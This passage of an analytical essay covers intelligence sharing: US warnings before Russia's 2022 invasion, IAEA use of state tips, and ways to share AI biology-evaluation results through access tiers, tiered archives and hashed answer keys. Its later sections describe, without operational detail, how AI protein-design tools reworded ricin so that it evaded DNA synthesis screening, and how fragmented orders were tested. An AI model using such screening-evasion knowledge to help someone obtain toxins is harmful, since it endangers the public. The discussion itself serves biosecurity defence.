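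White House officials told Calabresi that they released only judgments in which the agencies had high confidence. Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024) found in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war* that some later releases were based on medium- or low-confidence judgments. They quote an official who thought the intelligence didn't need to be solid as long as Washington spoke before Putin acted. That seems unwise, because each release that proves wrong makes later warnings harder to believe.

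American officials gave allies some of the extra proof they asked for, but withheld the intercepts and agents' reports themselves. When Kuleba pressed for details in mid-November, he got none. By 12 January the Americans were sharing more, and Burns told Zelensky in Kyiv that Russia planned to seize Hostomel airport, near the capital, and fly in troops. Zelensky and others still complained that they were told too little about the sources of such claims.

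Sullivan later denied that this had mattered, saying "It's not like we held back something" that would have made all the difference. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Haines's description of the evidence supports him. She said her agencies never found a single invasion plan and nobody in the intercepted conversations openly mentioned an invasion, but some of what they discussed made sense only if one was coming. An ally who saw the transcripts would therefore have seen only fragments, and would still have had to accept the American interpretation of them.

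### Troops and intentions

Hardly anyone disputed that Russia was massing troops near Ukraine. Commercial satellites photographed them, Russian soldiers posted about their journeys on social media, and amateur investigators tracked their units. France's military intelligence service, the DRM, later said it had had a clear and comprehensive picture of the build-up since the previous autumn's exercises. Estonia's foreign intelligence service judged that Russia would be ready for a full-scale operation from the second half of February and would then need only a political decision to launch it.

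All this was evidence that Russia could invade, but the dispute was about whether Putin would. Huminski (2023) observed in *Russia, Ukraine, and the Future Use of Strategic Intelligence* that open sources could confirm where forces were, but not what the Kremlin intended. The build-up gave skeptics little reason to change their minds, because Russia would have massed troops for a bluff as well as an attack. Someone who gave an invasion a 10% chance and a bluff a 90% chance would have kept about the same odds after seeing more tanks arrive.

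Blood supplies were better evidence, since a bluff doesn't need them, though a careful bluffer might send them too. If Russia would move blood to the border before nine in ten invasions but only three in ten bluffs, the news would raise the skeptic's estimate of the chance of invasion from 10% to 25%. The skeptic would still think a bluff was three times as likely. Tests of AI models have a similar limit. A high virology score is evidence of what a model could help someone do, but it is little evidence of whether anyone will try.

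The agreement between London and Washington was also weaker evidence than two independent judgments would have been. British analysts assessed the fake-film claim themselves before endorsing it in public. But Jones notes that some years earlier the CIA, MI6, Ukrainian military intelligence and the Dutch service had agreed to pool what they knew about Russia. An outsider could not tell how much of the British view came from separate sources, which was also the problem with Curveball's reports in 2002. Commercial satellite images gave firmer corroboration, but only of the part of the warnings that nobody doubted.

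### Why so many allies doubted it

Officials and commentators most often blamed doubts about the warnings on the memory of Iraq. Oana Lungescu, a former NATO spokesperson, made the connection in RUSI's *Intelligence sharing by the US and its allies has saved lives* (2025). Secretary of State Antony Blinken acknowledged at the UN Security Council on 17 February 2022 that some people recalled earlier intelligence that had not been borne out. Iraq explains some of the doubt, but it can't be the main reason, because Britain had been as wrong about Iraq as the United States and the British government still believed the warning. Zelensky doubted it for reasons that had little to do with Iraq.

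Secrecy about the sources also made the warnings somewhat less convincing. A German official told Michaels (2024), in *Caught off guard?*, that policymakers had doubted the British and American disclosures because they did not know the sources. Huminski adds that the French and German services probably had poor access to the Kremlin, so they could not supply the missing evidence. But Michaels also found that researchers at German universities and think tanks, who had no secret sources, gave a steady flow of timely and accurate warnings between November 2021 and the invasion. Experts told her that the government had shown little interest in discussing a large-scale attack. Sharing more intercepts would therefore not have helped much.

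Officials in Paris, Berlin and Kyiv doubted that Russia would invade because an invasion seemed to make no sense. General Thierry Burkhard, France's chief of defence staff, said his services had thought that conquering Ukraine would have "a monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. German foreign policy officials told Michaels the same thing. Their estimate was good, as by August 2023 American officials privately put Russian casualties at 300,000, including 120,000 dead. But they wrongly assumed that Putin had made the same estimate. Gustafson and colleagues call this mirror imaging, which means attributing one's own reasoning to an adversary.

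American intelligence had evidence on this point. Huminski quotes a press report from before the invasion, which said intercepted communications showed some Russian officials worrying that the war would be harder and costlier than Putin realised. This was probably more useful to a French analyst than another troop count, because it explained how Putin could still go ahead with a ruinous plan.

Recent experience also favoured the skeptics. Most of the troops had gone home after the build-up in April. American officials then thought an attack likely on 20 January, and Biden told allies that it could come on 16 February, but both dates were wrong. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, later said that the British and Americans had been a little more courageous in their judgments and had got the timing right after getting it wrong before. People who have heard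 two wrong dates will naturally discount a third, even though attack dates are hard to predict because a leader can give the final order only hours ahead.

Zelensky also feared that talk of war would empty the country and wreck the economy, and estimates of the economic damage exceeded $15 billion. He worried, too, that a full mobilisation would give Putin an excuse to invade. He therefore had reason to sound calmer in public than he was, so his public statements are weak evidence of what he believed. Still, an adviser close to him said that Zelensky thought until the last moment that Putin was bluffing.

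Ukraine's military intelligence took a different view. Its chief, Kyrylo Budanov, said in November that Russia would attack in January or February, and that his assessment was almost the same as the Americans'. The army's commander, Valery Zaluzhny, pressed for faster mobilisation but met political resistance. Ukrainian planners expected the main attack in the east, where fighting had continued since 2014, and treated the forces north of Kyiv as a diversion. When the invasion began, the Russians outnumbered the defenders north of Kyiv twelve to one.

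### Four aims, four results

The disclosures did not deter Putin. Haines said that the public releases had been partly meant to deter him, and admitted that "we didn't prevent the war." Gustafson and colleagues argue that governments should never expect publication to deter an attack. Successful deterrence would also have been hard to recognise. If Putin had backed down in February, the skeptics would have concluded that he had been bluffing, and American intelligence would have looked wrong again.

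John Kirby, then the Pentagon's spokesman, says the releases "bought at least a week". On 10 February the agencies expected an attack around the 16th or 17th, and it came on the 24th. Outsiders can't tell a delayed invasion from a wrong prediction, so the agencies may simply have had the date wrong.

Scholars disagree about whether the campaign convinced allies before the invasion. Huminski calls this effort "decidedly successful", while Gustafson and colleagues conclude that the American assessments had no immediate effect on allies. The second view fits the record better. Kahl reportedly told Burns shortly before the invasion that Russia would not invade. He was in Kyiv when it started. He has since said that his service was confident of a large-scale attack two weeks ahead. However, on 16 February it told a parliamentary committee that Russia was ready but that nobody had yet given the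 order.

That last statement may have been accurate, and American officials had said much the same for months. On 18 February, Biden said for the first time that he was convinced Putin had decided to invade, as Michigan Public (2022) reported. Washington's achievement before the invasion was the December agreement to plan for one without agreeing on how likely it was. This required much less evidence than changing minds would have, because even a government that put the chance of war at 10% could see the sense in preparing for it.

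The campaign worked better against pretexts for the invasion. On 18 February an explosion hit separatist-held Donetsk, and local leaders called on Moscow to intervene. Calabresi judges that Russia went ahead with its false flag but got no diplomatic cover from it, because reporters and governments had been told to expect one. Huminski thinks the warnings may have stopped other provocations, but points out that this matters only if Putin needed an excuse and Western governments were the audience for it.

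However, the claims that Russia was planning a pretext were the weakest as evidence. When Ned Price, the State Department spokesman, described the planned film on 3 February, the Associated Press reporter Matt Lee asked what evidence he had. Price repeated the allegation. Even if no film appeared, the allegation wouldn't be disproved, because the Americans could say that they had prevented it. Powell's claim that inspectors would find nothing had the same flaw. The forecast of an invasion was easier to judge, at least after Russia invaded.

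The strongest argument for the disclosures is the speed of the response that followed. American officials had spent months preparing sanctions and planning for likely consequences such as refugees and cuts in Russian gas. Early warning had strengthened the case in London for sending anti-tank missiles to Ukraine before the attack. Biden ordered more ground forces to NATO's eastern members within 24 hours of the invasion. Burns said that allied leaders credited American intelligence with helping to hold the alliance together, though as head of the CIA he was not a neutral judge. The invasion would have united most of Europe anyway, but sanctions and military plans take longer to prepare, and the warning probably made the difference there. It had much less effect outside the West, and Huminski singles out China and India as important audiences that the campaign failed to persuade.

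The harm to sources is unknown. Jones notes that every release identifies a person or organisation that the United States is spying on. Huminski thinks such specific details must have set off a search for leaks in Moscow. If that search succeeded, neither government would have much reason to announce it.

### Wrong about the war

The agencies that foresaw the attack badly misjudged how it would go. American analysts thought Kyiv could easily fall. Oleksiy Danilov, the secretary of Ukraine's security council, recalled being told that Russia would conquer the country in four to five days. Some American officials predicted between 3,000 and 10,000 Russian military deaths. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine War* describes experts' judgments of the two armies as "wildly at variance with reality". General Scott Berrier, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, admitted that he had questioned the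 Ukrainians' will to fight and had been wrong to do so. Burns, however, said that analysts had never doubted the Ukrainians' determination.

Gustafson and colleagues suggest that analysts were overcorrecting after Afghanistan, where the government had collapsed in August 2021 much faster than expected. They also give a simpler reason: analysts can count tanks and aircraft, but they can judge training, morale and command only in battle. The Americans read Putin's intentions better than most of their allies did and counted his troops correctly, but they overrated what those troops could do, even though capability is usually considered easier to observe than intention. The error may have kept Ukraine from getting more weapons sooner, which some critics argue the West could have sent.

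The French had made the opposite mistake. They correctly expected the war to be very costly for Russia, but wrongly concluded that Putin would not invade. An ally that trusted Washington's assessment in February 2022 would have prepared for the invasion but expected Kyiv to fall. It would have needed to see the reasoning behind both predictions to accept the first and challenge the second.

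## Giving secret intelligence to the nuclear inspectors

A government with secret evidence can also give it to a body that can check it independently. For nuclear weapons, that body is the IAEA, whose staff exposed the Niger letters as forgeries in 2003. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build any and declare their nuclear material to the agency, whose inspectors verify the declarations. A government that suspects another of cheating can tip off the inspectors in confidence. The inspectors follow up with questions, visits and samples, and the agency reports its findings without revealing the source.

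### From a tip to a finding

Routine inspections had missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, which was discovered after the Gulf War of 1991. *IAEA Verification Activities* (2020), by Maslov and Ustinov, two Russian diplomats in Vienna, describes the argument that followed on the agency's board. Hans Blix, then the director general, said that without outside information about where to look, the agency would have become a "paper tiger". He wanted to accept intelligence from member states, though he admitted that they might have ulterior motives for supplying it. Two specialists reporting directly to him would assess it.

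Western governments supported Blix. Developing countries in the Group of 77 objected that the agency would become another Interpol, working from the files of national spy services. In February 1992 the board confirmed that inspectors could check whether a state's declarations were complete as well as correct, but it did not take up Blix's call for governments to share their intelligence. Blix went ahead anyway, and by May 1993 his staff were collecting it.

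A handover can be as simple as a meeting. In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), Carnegie and Carson describe intelligence officers briefing a few senior officials, who lock away whatever the officers leave behind. Hibbs notes in *Intel Inside* (2012) that a government will degrade a photograph before giving it to inspectors, which hides what its cameras can do but makes the picture harder to authenticate.

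The IAEA first explained its procedures in detail in its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). Its safeguards department, which runs the inspections, keeps its files on a separate network, logs all activity there and stores secret papers in safes inside secure offices. Staff see only what their duties require and must keep the secrets after they leave the agency.

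Tips make up a very small part of what the analysts have. Each year states send the agency about 700,000 entries in nuclear accounting reports, and about 20 commercial suppliers sell it satellite images. A team for each country compares all of this with the inspectors' own measurements. If a tip alleges secret enrichment at a laboratory, for example, inspectors can wipe the surfaces with cloths and have the dust analysed. Uranium particles that match nothing the state has declared would support the tip with evidence that the informant did not supply, once the analysts had ruled out a mislabelled or contaminated sample. (An inspectorate for AI models would have to run its own tests to get anything comparable.)

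The agency always asks the accused state for an explanation first, and says most cases end there. If the answers don't satisfy it, the director general can take the matter to the 35-member Board of Governors, which may declare the state in breach of its obligations and report it to the UN Security Council. Board members usually get the agency's conclusions and a description of the evidence, but not the original intelligence. The IAEA told them in 2014 that some tips had proved accurate and others had lacked credibility, but it didn't say how many of each, so outsiders can't judge how often its informants are right.

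### A vault for other people's secrets

Carnegie and Carson argue that international organisations sometimes help states cooperate more by keeping information secret than by spreading it, which is how scholars have usually thought they help. In their theory, a government that has learned of another's violation would gain an "incrimination benefit" from exposing it. Exposure also has "adaptation costs", because the target, or anyone else who learns how the government found out, can change its behaviour. The disclosure dilemma arises only when both the benefit and the costs are substantial.

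Disclosing intelligence can do serious harm. In Carnegie and Carson's example from the Bosnian war, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves, and Serbian forces went back to dig up the graves and scatter the evidence. In March 1963, the director of the CIA complained that publishing the U-2 photographs the previous year had impaired American intelligence collection, though outsiders saw little harm. In 1978, the United States had clear signs that Pakistan was lying about its nuclear weapons programme but kept them to itself.

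Removing the sensitive details, as with a tear line, makes a warning harder to believe, and showing the full evidence only to close allies persuades too few governments. Carnegie and Carson point out that the United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a nuclear programme but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA's board. An organisation that can keep a secret and is known for unbiased technical judgment can solve this problem by receiving the evidence, checking it, and sharing only its conclusion.

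The agency receiving the evidence doesn't have to be leak-proof. Suppose that exposing a violation would bring a government a benefit of 3, and losing its source would do it a harm of 10. Publishing the evidence would then do it more harm than good. But if it gives the evidence to an agency with a one in five chance of leaking it, the expected harm falls to 2, and sharing becomes worthwhile. One official told Carnegie and Carson that member states expected a few governments skilled in cyber espionage to get into some of his organisation's systems. They used the systems anyway because most other governments couldn't get in.

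Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, tested the theory using new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and an analysis of every known case of nuclear proliferation. They used the agency's reforms of the early 1990s to measure its ability to protect intelligence, comparing the periods before and after. They found that stronger protection led governments to share more intelligence and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The theory also implies that governments will inform on rivals more than on friends. A review of the book, Ethics & International Affairs' *Briefly Noted* (2021), reports that the United States shared the most intelligence and that countries outside its alliances, such as Iran, came under more scrutiny as a result.

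Several other changes in the same few years could each have increased sharing without better protection of secrets. The Cold War ended, Iraq's programme frightened governments that had paid little attention to inspections, and the agency gained a firmer right to look for undeclared sites. Carnegie and Carson consider the end of the Cold War as an alternative explanation. The focus on rivals counts against some other explanations, such as better satellites, which can photograph friends as well as enemies. But it also fits the simpler explanation that Washington turned its attention to Iran and North Korea after losing its main adversary.

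The result on sharing is easier to accept than the one on facilities. A count of suspected sites omits any that nobody suspects, so the count would fall if cheating states became better at hiding them. The data on sharing have a milder version of this problem, because researchers can count only the handovers that somebody later revealed, and early ones may have stayed secret. Because there are few proliferators to compare, the histories of individual countries are at least as informative as the statistics.

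### North Korea's buried waste

In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single batch in 1990. Inspectors arrived in June and, according to the IAEA, received much cooperation. Samples they took at the separation plant contradicted the declaration.

One test showed how long ago the plutonium had been separated. Plutonium contains an isotope, plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium about every 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again from zero. After one year there is about 5% as much americium as plutonium-241, after two years 10%, and after three years 16%. The samples had different ages, which pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. North Korea had apparently made more plutonium than it had admitted, and the waste from the separations could have shown how much.

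American satellite images indicated where the waste might be. The agency asked to visit two sites that seemed connected with waste storage, and North Korea refused. In February 1993 Blix took the unusual step of showing the board the images in a closed session. In a recollection published by PNNL, an American government laboratory, a former IAEA official described a sequence of images in which a waste area disappeared under earth, grass and newly planted trees. He thought this was enough to persuade the board to back a special inspection, a rarely used power to demand access beyond routine visits.

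North Korea complained that the agency was acting on the intelligence of a hostile country and trying to open up military sites. In March it announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the board voted 28 to 2, with four abstentions, to declare it in breach. The board added, in the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* sent to all members, that the agency could not verify that North Korea had kept its nuclear material out of weapons.

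The photographs were persuasive because other evidence supported them. The inspectors had found the discrepancy in their own samples, so nobody on the board had to trust American analysts about the plutonium. The images only had to justify a visit, and inspectors could then have dug up the ground. Powell's pictures of Taji ten years later had no such support. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993 and froze its reactor in a deal with the United States the following year, but despite the board's vote, the inspectors never got the special inspection they had requested.

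### A reactor that no longer existed

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. Israel and the United States believed it was a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help, but neither had told the IAEA about it. American officials did not brief the agency or the public until 24 April 2008. They showed photographs of the building's interior, which resembled North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. They expressed high confidence that it was a reactor but low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because they had not found a plant for separating plutonium.

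The officials said they had waited because publicity might have driven Syria to retaliate. Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix at the IAEA, criticised them for withholding the information and Israel for bombing before his inspectors could check. Syria had used the seven months to clear the rubble and put up a new building.

Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found particles of processed uranium that matched nothing Syria had declared. Syria said the uranium came from Israeli missiles, which the agency thought unlikely. After Syria refused further visits, the agency took until May 2011 to conclude that the building had very likely been a reactor. The board then found Syria in breach by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and the Security Council took no action.

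If the agency had inspected the site in the summer of 2007, it could have settled in an afternoon a question that ended up taking three years. But Israel had reason to avoid an inspection, which would have warned Syria and given it time to prepare, and bombing the reactor after it started up could have spread radioactive material. Carnegie and Carson's theory would not predict disclosure in such a case. A government that intends to act alone gains little from convincing the board, and it may go to the inspectors only afterwards, when it wants others to accept what it did.

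### The documents on Iran

In 2005 American officials showed the IAEA documents that had reportedly come from an Iranian laptop. The documents described uranium processing, explosives tests and changes to a missile's nose cone that would have made room for a nuclear warhead. Iran called the documents forgeries but accepted that some of the details were accurate, and said these concerned civilian or conventional military work.

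The agency could not easily show Iran the evidence that Iran was supposed to answer. In May 2008 it reported that it had received much of the material only in electronic form and was not allowed to give Iran copies. ElBaradei said his staff had limited means of authenticating it, but his successor, Yukiya Amano, published a long account of the evidence in November 2011 and judged it credible overall. Hibbs called this a calculated risk. The evidence came from more than ten member states and the agency's own inquiries, but the board could not tell whether these governments had separate sources.

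A year later officials from a country critical of Iran leaked a graph to the Associated Press, which reported that it suggested work on a bomb. Physicists soon noticed that the graph's curves for power and energy were inconsistent by orders of magnitude. Hibbs thought that inspectors had probably already seen the graph and had argued about whether it was genuine. The leak damaged the agency too, because it made the rest of the file look less reliable. In December 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003, which had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies. It found no credible sign of such work after 2009.

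The argument resumed in April 2018, when Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, announced that Israeli agents had taken half a ton of nuclear files from Tehran. Israel gave the files to the agency. That September, at the United Nations, Netanyahu accused the agency of doing nothing with them and named a warehouse in the Turquzabad district of Tehran. Amano replied that the agency took no information at face value. But early in 2019 his inspectors sampled the warehouse and found particles of processed uranium.

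In 2020 the agency asked to visit two more places. As Maslov and Ustinov report, Iran replied that "merely forwarding some papers" based on fabricated intelligence did not oblige it to answer. In June the board voted to call on Iran to give access, with Russia and China against. It was the board's first vote on such a matter in almost ten years. Inspectors visited both places that summer and found processed uranium at each.

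The samples were stronger evidence than the documents, which Israel could have forged. Inspectors had now found uranium at three sites that Iran had never declared. But most of the suspected work was old, and the particles could not confirm the documents' claims about warheads. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and Iranian leaders accused the agency of providing the pretext.

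### Who chooses the leads

All three investigations concerned adversaries of the United States. Governments choose which secrets to hand over, and Carnegie and Carson accept that this gives well-informed states quiet influence over whom the agency investigates, because they can "turn the spigot of sensitive information on and off."

South Korea is a better example of apparent favouritism than the usual one, that Iran has faced more scrutiny than Pakistan. Pakistan never joined the NPT, and its agreements with the agency cover only particular facilities and materials, so inspectors have no right to search the whole country. In 2004 South Korea, an American ally, admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. The board expressed serious concern but did not declare a breach. South Korea had owned up and cooperated, which Iran had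 not, but the board's leniency still gave critics a reason to suspect favouritism.

The agency can reject bad tips, as it did with the Niger letters, and it now has its own commercial satellite images, but it can't do much about tips it never receives. The Washington Institute's *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism* (2009) recommended giving the agency a full intelligence office. Carnegie and Carson doubt that governments would allow an international body to collect secrets for itself, because it might later use that power against them. Rivals of the United States could also submit more intelligence about American allies, though few have spy services that could match America's.

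### What the accused may see

An accused government can't show that evidence is forged without examining it, and an innocent one may be unable to prove that it has no secret programme. Maslov and Ustinov defend a Russian proposal that the agency should use outside intelligence in its conclusions only if it is ready to defend that intelligence in open discussion with member states. American officials have answered that Russia was trying to undermine the agency's ability to weigh all the available information. Russia clearly has an interest in protecting its friends, but the complaint would be reasonable from any country.

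If the proposal were applied strictly, governments would stop sharing anything they weren't willing to have discussed, which would bring back the original dilemma. It would be better to treat a tip differently from a finding. Inspectors don't need to reveal why they want to visit a warehouse, any more than the police must name an informant to a suspect. But before the board declares a breach, the accused government should be able to see and contest enough evidence to justify that finding, such as sample results. The North Korean case came close to meeting this standard, but the 2011 report on Iran did not, because much of it rested on documents that Iran could not inspect in full.

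### Listening in on Iraq

The worst abuse of an inspectorate involved the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which began searching Iraq for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles in 1991. It borrowed most of its staff and much of its equipment, including American U-2 planes, from governments. By the mid-1990s its inspectors believed that Iraqi security units were moving material before they arrived, so they began to record those units' radio traffic with help from several intelligence services.

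The same units guarded Saddam Hussein, so recordings that might reveal a hidden missile could also help a government that wanted to overthrow or kill him. In 1998 the United States took over the listening operation with automated equipment and sent the recordings home for decoding. Scott Ritter, an American inspector who resigned that August, complained that UNSCOM got little of the resulting intelligence. In March 1999 *The Washington Post* reported that for nearly three years American intelligence had also, without UNSCOM's knowledge, used equipment hidden in UNSCOM's video monitoring system to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

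American officials said the listening was meant to help the inspectors, which was a fair description of the first operation but not of the hidden one. Iraq had for years accused the inspectors of spying, often as an excuse for obstructing them, and the accusation now proved partly true. By then UNSCOM had already left Iraq, just before the American and British air strikes of December 1998. It never went back, and the Security Council replaced it a year later.

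Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence puts an inspectorate's legitimacy and a spy service's sources at risk. He still considers sharing essential, because spy services are better at finding the first signs of a secret programme, while inspectors can visit the site and have the standing to be believed about what they find there. He concludes that governments should make sharing more common and less controversial. The Syrian case supports his view, since the inspectors had no idea where to look until it was too late. The UNSCOM affair is a reason to restrict what information goes back to the spy services, but it is a weak argument against giving inspectors tips.

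Blix drew that conclusion when he took charge of UNSCOM's successor in 2000. Its staff worked for the United Nations instead of being on loan from their governments, and he insisted that intelligence should flow only one way, to the inspectors. The IAEA's statute likewise forbids its employees to take instructions from outside the agency. Under a strict one-way rule, a spy service never hears how its tips turned out, so it can't tell which of its sources are wrong. Blix could not apply the rule completely. In early 2003 he told the Security Council in public that his inspectors had visited sites recommended by Western intelligence and found no banned weapons.

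## Sharing biology findings through access tiers, hashed answers and secure enclaves

Evidence of dangerous biology capabilities is harder to share safely than evidence of uranium enrichment. Uranium dust on a cloth can show that a country has enriched uranium without teaching anyone how to do it. But a good test of whether an AI model could help someone make a pathogen concentrates on the steps where beginners fail, and its answer key explains how to get past them. A government that gave a skeptical partner the questions, the key and the model's correct answers would also give that partner a troubleshooting guide.

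Researchers have proposed sharing sensitive biology findings by showing the details only to vetted people, publishing test questions with hashed answers, or running the tests inside secure enclaves. The first method has already been used to share a real finding with outsiders, while the other two are still limited to proposals and small trials.

### The Forum's three tiers

An access tier is a level of detail reserved for a defined group of vetted people. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* applies the idea to biology tests of AI models. The Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It developed the tiers through discussions with experts.

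| Tier | What it contains | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The research question, the area of biology, the kind of test, who took part, which models, a sample question with any hazard removed, the method of analysis, the main results and the study's limitations | Anyone |
| Trusted networks | Full threat models (accounts of how an attack might unfold), detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results, and how testers boosted the model's performance | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors and go-betweens |
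| Private | Specific weaknesses of a model, training data and private question sets | The developer, the evaluator and, where appropriate, national security agencies |

Many of these items can change tier depending on the result. A developer would normally name the model it tested, but it should leave the name out if that would point attackers to a badly protected model. It can share a weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set time such as 12 months. Many of the experts wanted developers to publish the methods used to boost a model's performance, because a low score means little if nobody tried hard to raise it, but too few agreed to put these methods in the public tier.

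Under these rules, the public gets the least detail about the most alarming findings. Some experts told the Forum that developers should be more open when claiming that a model lacks a dangerous ability, since that result is of little use to attackers. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, its developer may publish little more than the overall level of risk. This limits the hazard, but a skeptic outside the trusted networks then sees the conclusion without the evidence, much like an ally who reads only the text below a tear line. The Forum lists the kinds of people who belong in a trusted network but sets no procedure for admitting them, so a skeptical foreign government has no obvious way to apply.

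### Redesigned toxins and the companies that print DNA

Researchers in a Microsoft-led study had to solve that problem for their own data. Laboratories order custom DNA from companies whose software compares each order with known dangerous sequences. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used openly available AI tools to redesign the toxin ricin on a computer. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares the method to rewording a sentence while keeping its meaning. The redesign changed the protein's building blocks but, according to the tools, kept the parts that make it poisonous.

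The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reported that virtually all of these sequences passed the screening at four DNA companies. The companies could confirm the flaw by running the sequences through their own software, without having to take Microsoft's word for it. When Horvitz took a paper on the finding to a workshop that October, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised him not to distribute it.

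The team then treated the problem as security engineers treat a new software flaw, keeping it secret until a fix was ready. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. Jacob Beal, who develops screening software at RTX BBN Technologies, asked early on whom they could safely tell. They decided to include anyone with the skill and tools to repeat the experiment within a few hours. That rule limited the harm from disclosure, since those people could have found the flaw themselves, but it left out officials who needed to know and could never have repeated the work.

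The results appeared in *Science* in October 2025. The team had generated more than 70,000 variants of 72 dangerous proteins and tested four screening tools on them. After the repair, the tools caught on average about 97% of the variants that computer predictions rated most likely to work. They caught a smaller share of the others, many of which would probably have been harmless.

The improvement was large, but the before and after figures come from different tests. The near-total failure was on the first batch of ricin variants, while the 97% is an average across many proteins, counting only their most plausible versions. Nobody had made the toxins to see whether they were still poisonous. A later laboratory study used harmless proteins as stand-ins and found that the design tools may not be good enough to produce a protein that still works and evades the repaired software. The flaw was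 real, but it may have been harder to exploit than the first result suggested.

Before publishing, Microsoft consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted everything published so that other researchers could repeat the work, while others wanted restraint. Microsoft published the paper but put the sensitive data and code behind several tiers of access. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, runs the system. Applicants give their identity, their employer and their reason for asking, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of secrecy. IBBIS may release material once the risk has faded, and the rules set out how to pass the archive to another organisation if IBBIS closes. Microsoft paid for an endowment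 to keep the system running. The company believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for hazardous information.

Outsiders still have some reason for caution, because most of the people who reported the repair had also taken part in it. The study's contributors included employees of DNA companies, makers of screening software and IBBIS itself. Their involvement was probably unavoidable, because nobody else could have changed the software. But it makes the archive more important, since a researcher with no stake in the result can apply for the data and check the 97% figure.

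The team used the system again in July 2026 for *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether the repaired software would still recognise redesigned sequences that a customer ordered in pieces. They cut 5,505 sequences into about 700,000 fragments. Two of the four tools reliably caught pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, the letters of DNA. The US government's 2024 framework asked screening tools to catch pieces of 200 nucleotides at first, and recommended that they handle 50 by October 2026. Other versions of the remaining two tools improved on their first results. At least three of the tools had recognised almost all of the sampled sequences when whole. The test therefore shows that cutting up a recognisable sequence rarely hides it, but not how the tools would handle pieces of a sequence they had missed when whole.

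Wittmann and colleagues again left the detailed data with IBBIS, and they identified the four software suppliers only as Provider 1 to Provider 4. This stops an attacker from looking up which DNA company uses the weakest tool, but it also stops DNA companies from looking up which tool is best, even though Wittmann and colleagues warn that the tools' performance on short fragments varied widely.

### Why the bird-flu papers appeared in full

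*Science* had faced a similar choice in 2011, when no such archive existed. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each led a team that altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The editors were willing to consider this if the government found a way to give the details to scientists who needed them.

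American officials began to design a system for sharing the missing pages, but they had only a few weeks. Nobody had agreed who would hold the pages, who would qualify to read them or what would happen to a reader who passed them on. American export controls exempt openly published research but can apply to results that scientists withhold, so sending the details to a laboratory in Asia might have required a licence. If a government agency had kept the details, someone could have requested them under freedom of information law. Countries that had supplied virus samples also expected to see what researchers learned from them.

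In February 2012, flu researchers and health officials meeting at the World Health Organization concluded that nobody could build a workable system quickly enough, and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The American board then read revised versions and, at the end of March, voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both appeared by the end of June, after Fouchier applied under protest for an export licence the Dutch government demanded.

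The lack of a system was only one reason for the reversal. The revised papers explained the work more clearly, and Fouchier had pointed out that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air did not die from it. Many scientists also thought the details would help laboratories spot dangerous changes in wild bird flu. But if an archive like the one at IBBIS had been running in 2011, the board would have had a third option to consider.

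Tiered access works best when a small group can build the defence, so it would have been much harder to run for flu than for the redesigned toxins. Microsoft needed to reach a few makers of screening software, who could repair the flaw for everyone else, and it spent two years on the project before publishing. No similar patch existed for bird flu. The defenders were the laboratories that monitored outbreaks around the world, and an archive open to all of them would have been difficult to keep secret.

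### Publishing the questions and scrambling the answers

A second approach lets anyone run the test. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. The same text always produces the same code, a change of one letter produces a completely different one, and there is no practical way to work backwards from the code to the text. Websites store passwords like this, so that they can check a password without keeping a copy of it. (A hash commitment uses the same property to fix a secret finding in advance of its release.)

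Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed using it to protect the answer key of a dangerous test:

1. Several experts write questions about their field, hash the answers and send the questions and codes to an auditor.
2. The auditor sends each expert the questions that the others wrote, without the codes. The experts answer the ones they can and hash their answers in the same way.
3. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered, and any question on which their codes disagree.
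4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions in plain text, with the agreed codes in place of the answers.

A developer can then ask a model the questions, hash its replies and count how many match the hashed answers. The auditor never learns the answers. If the model gets a question wrong, the developer learns only that the reply was wrong.

The experts hash each answer together with its question, a precaution called salting. An attacker then has to hash a long list of chemical names again for each question, rather than hashing it once and comparing the results with every code in the key.

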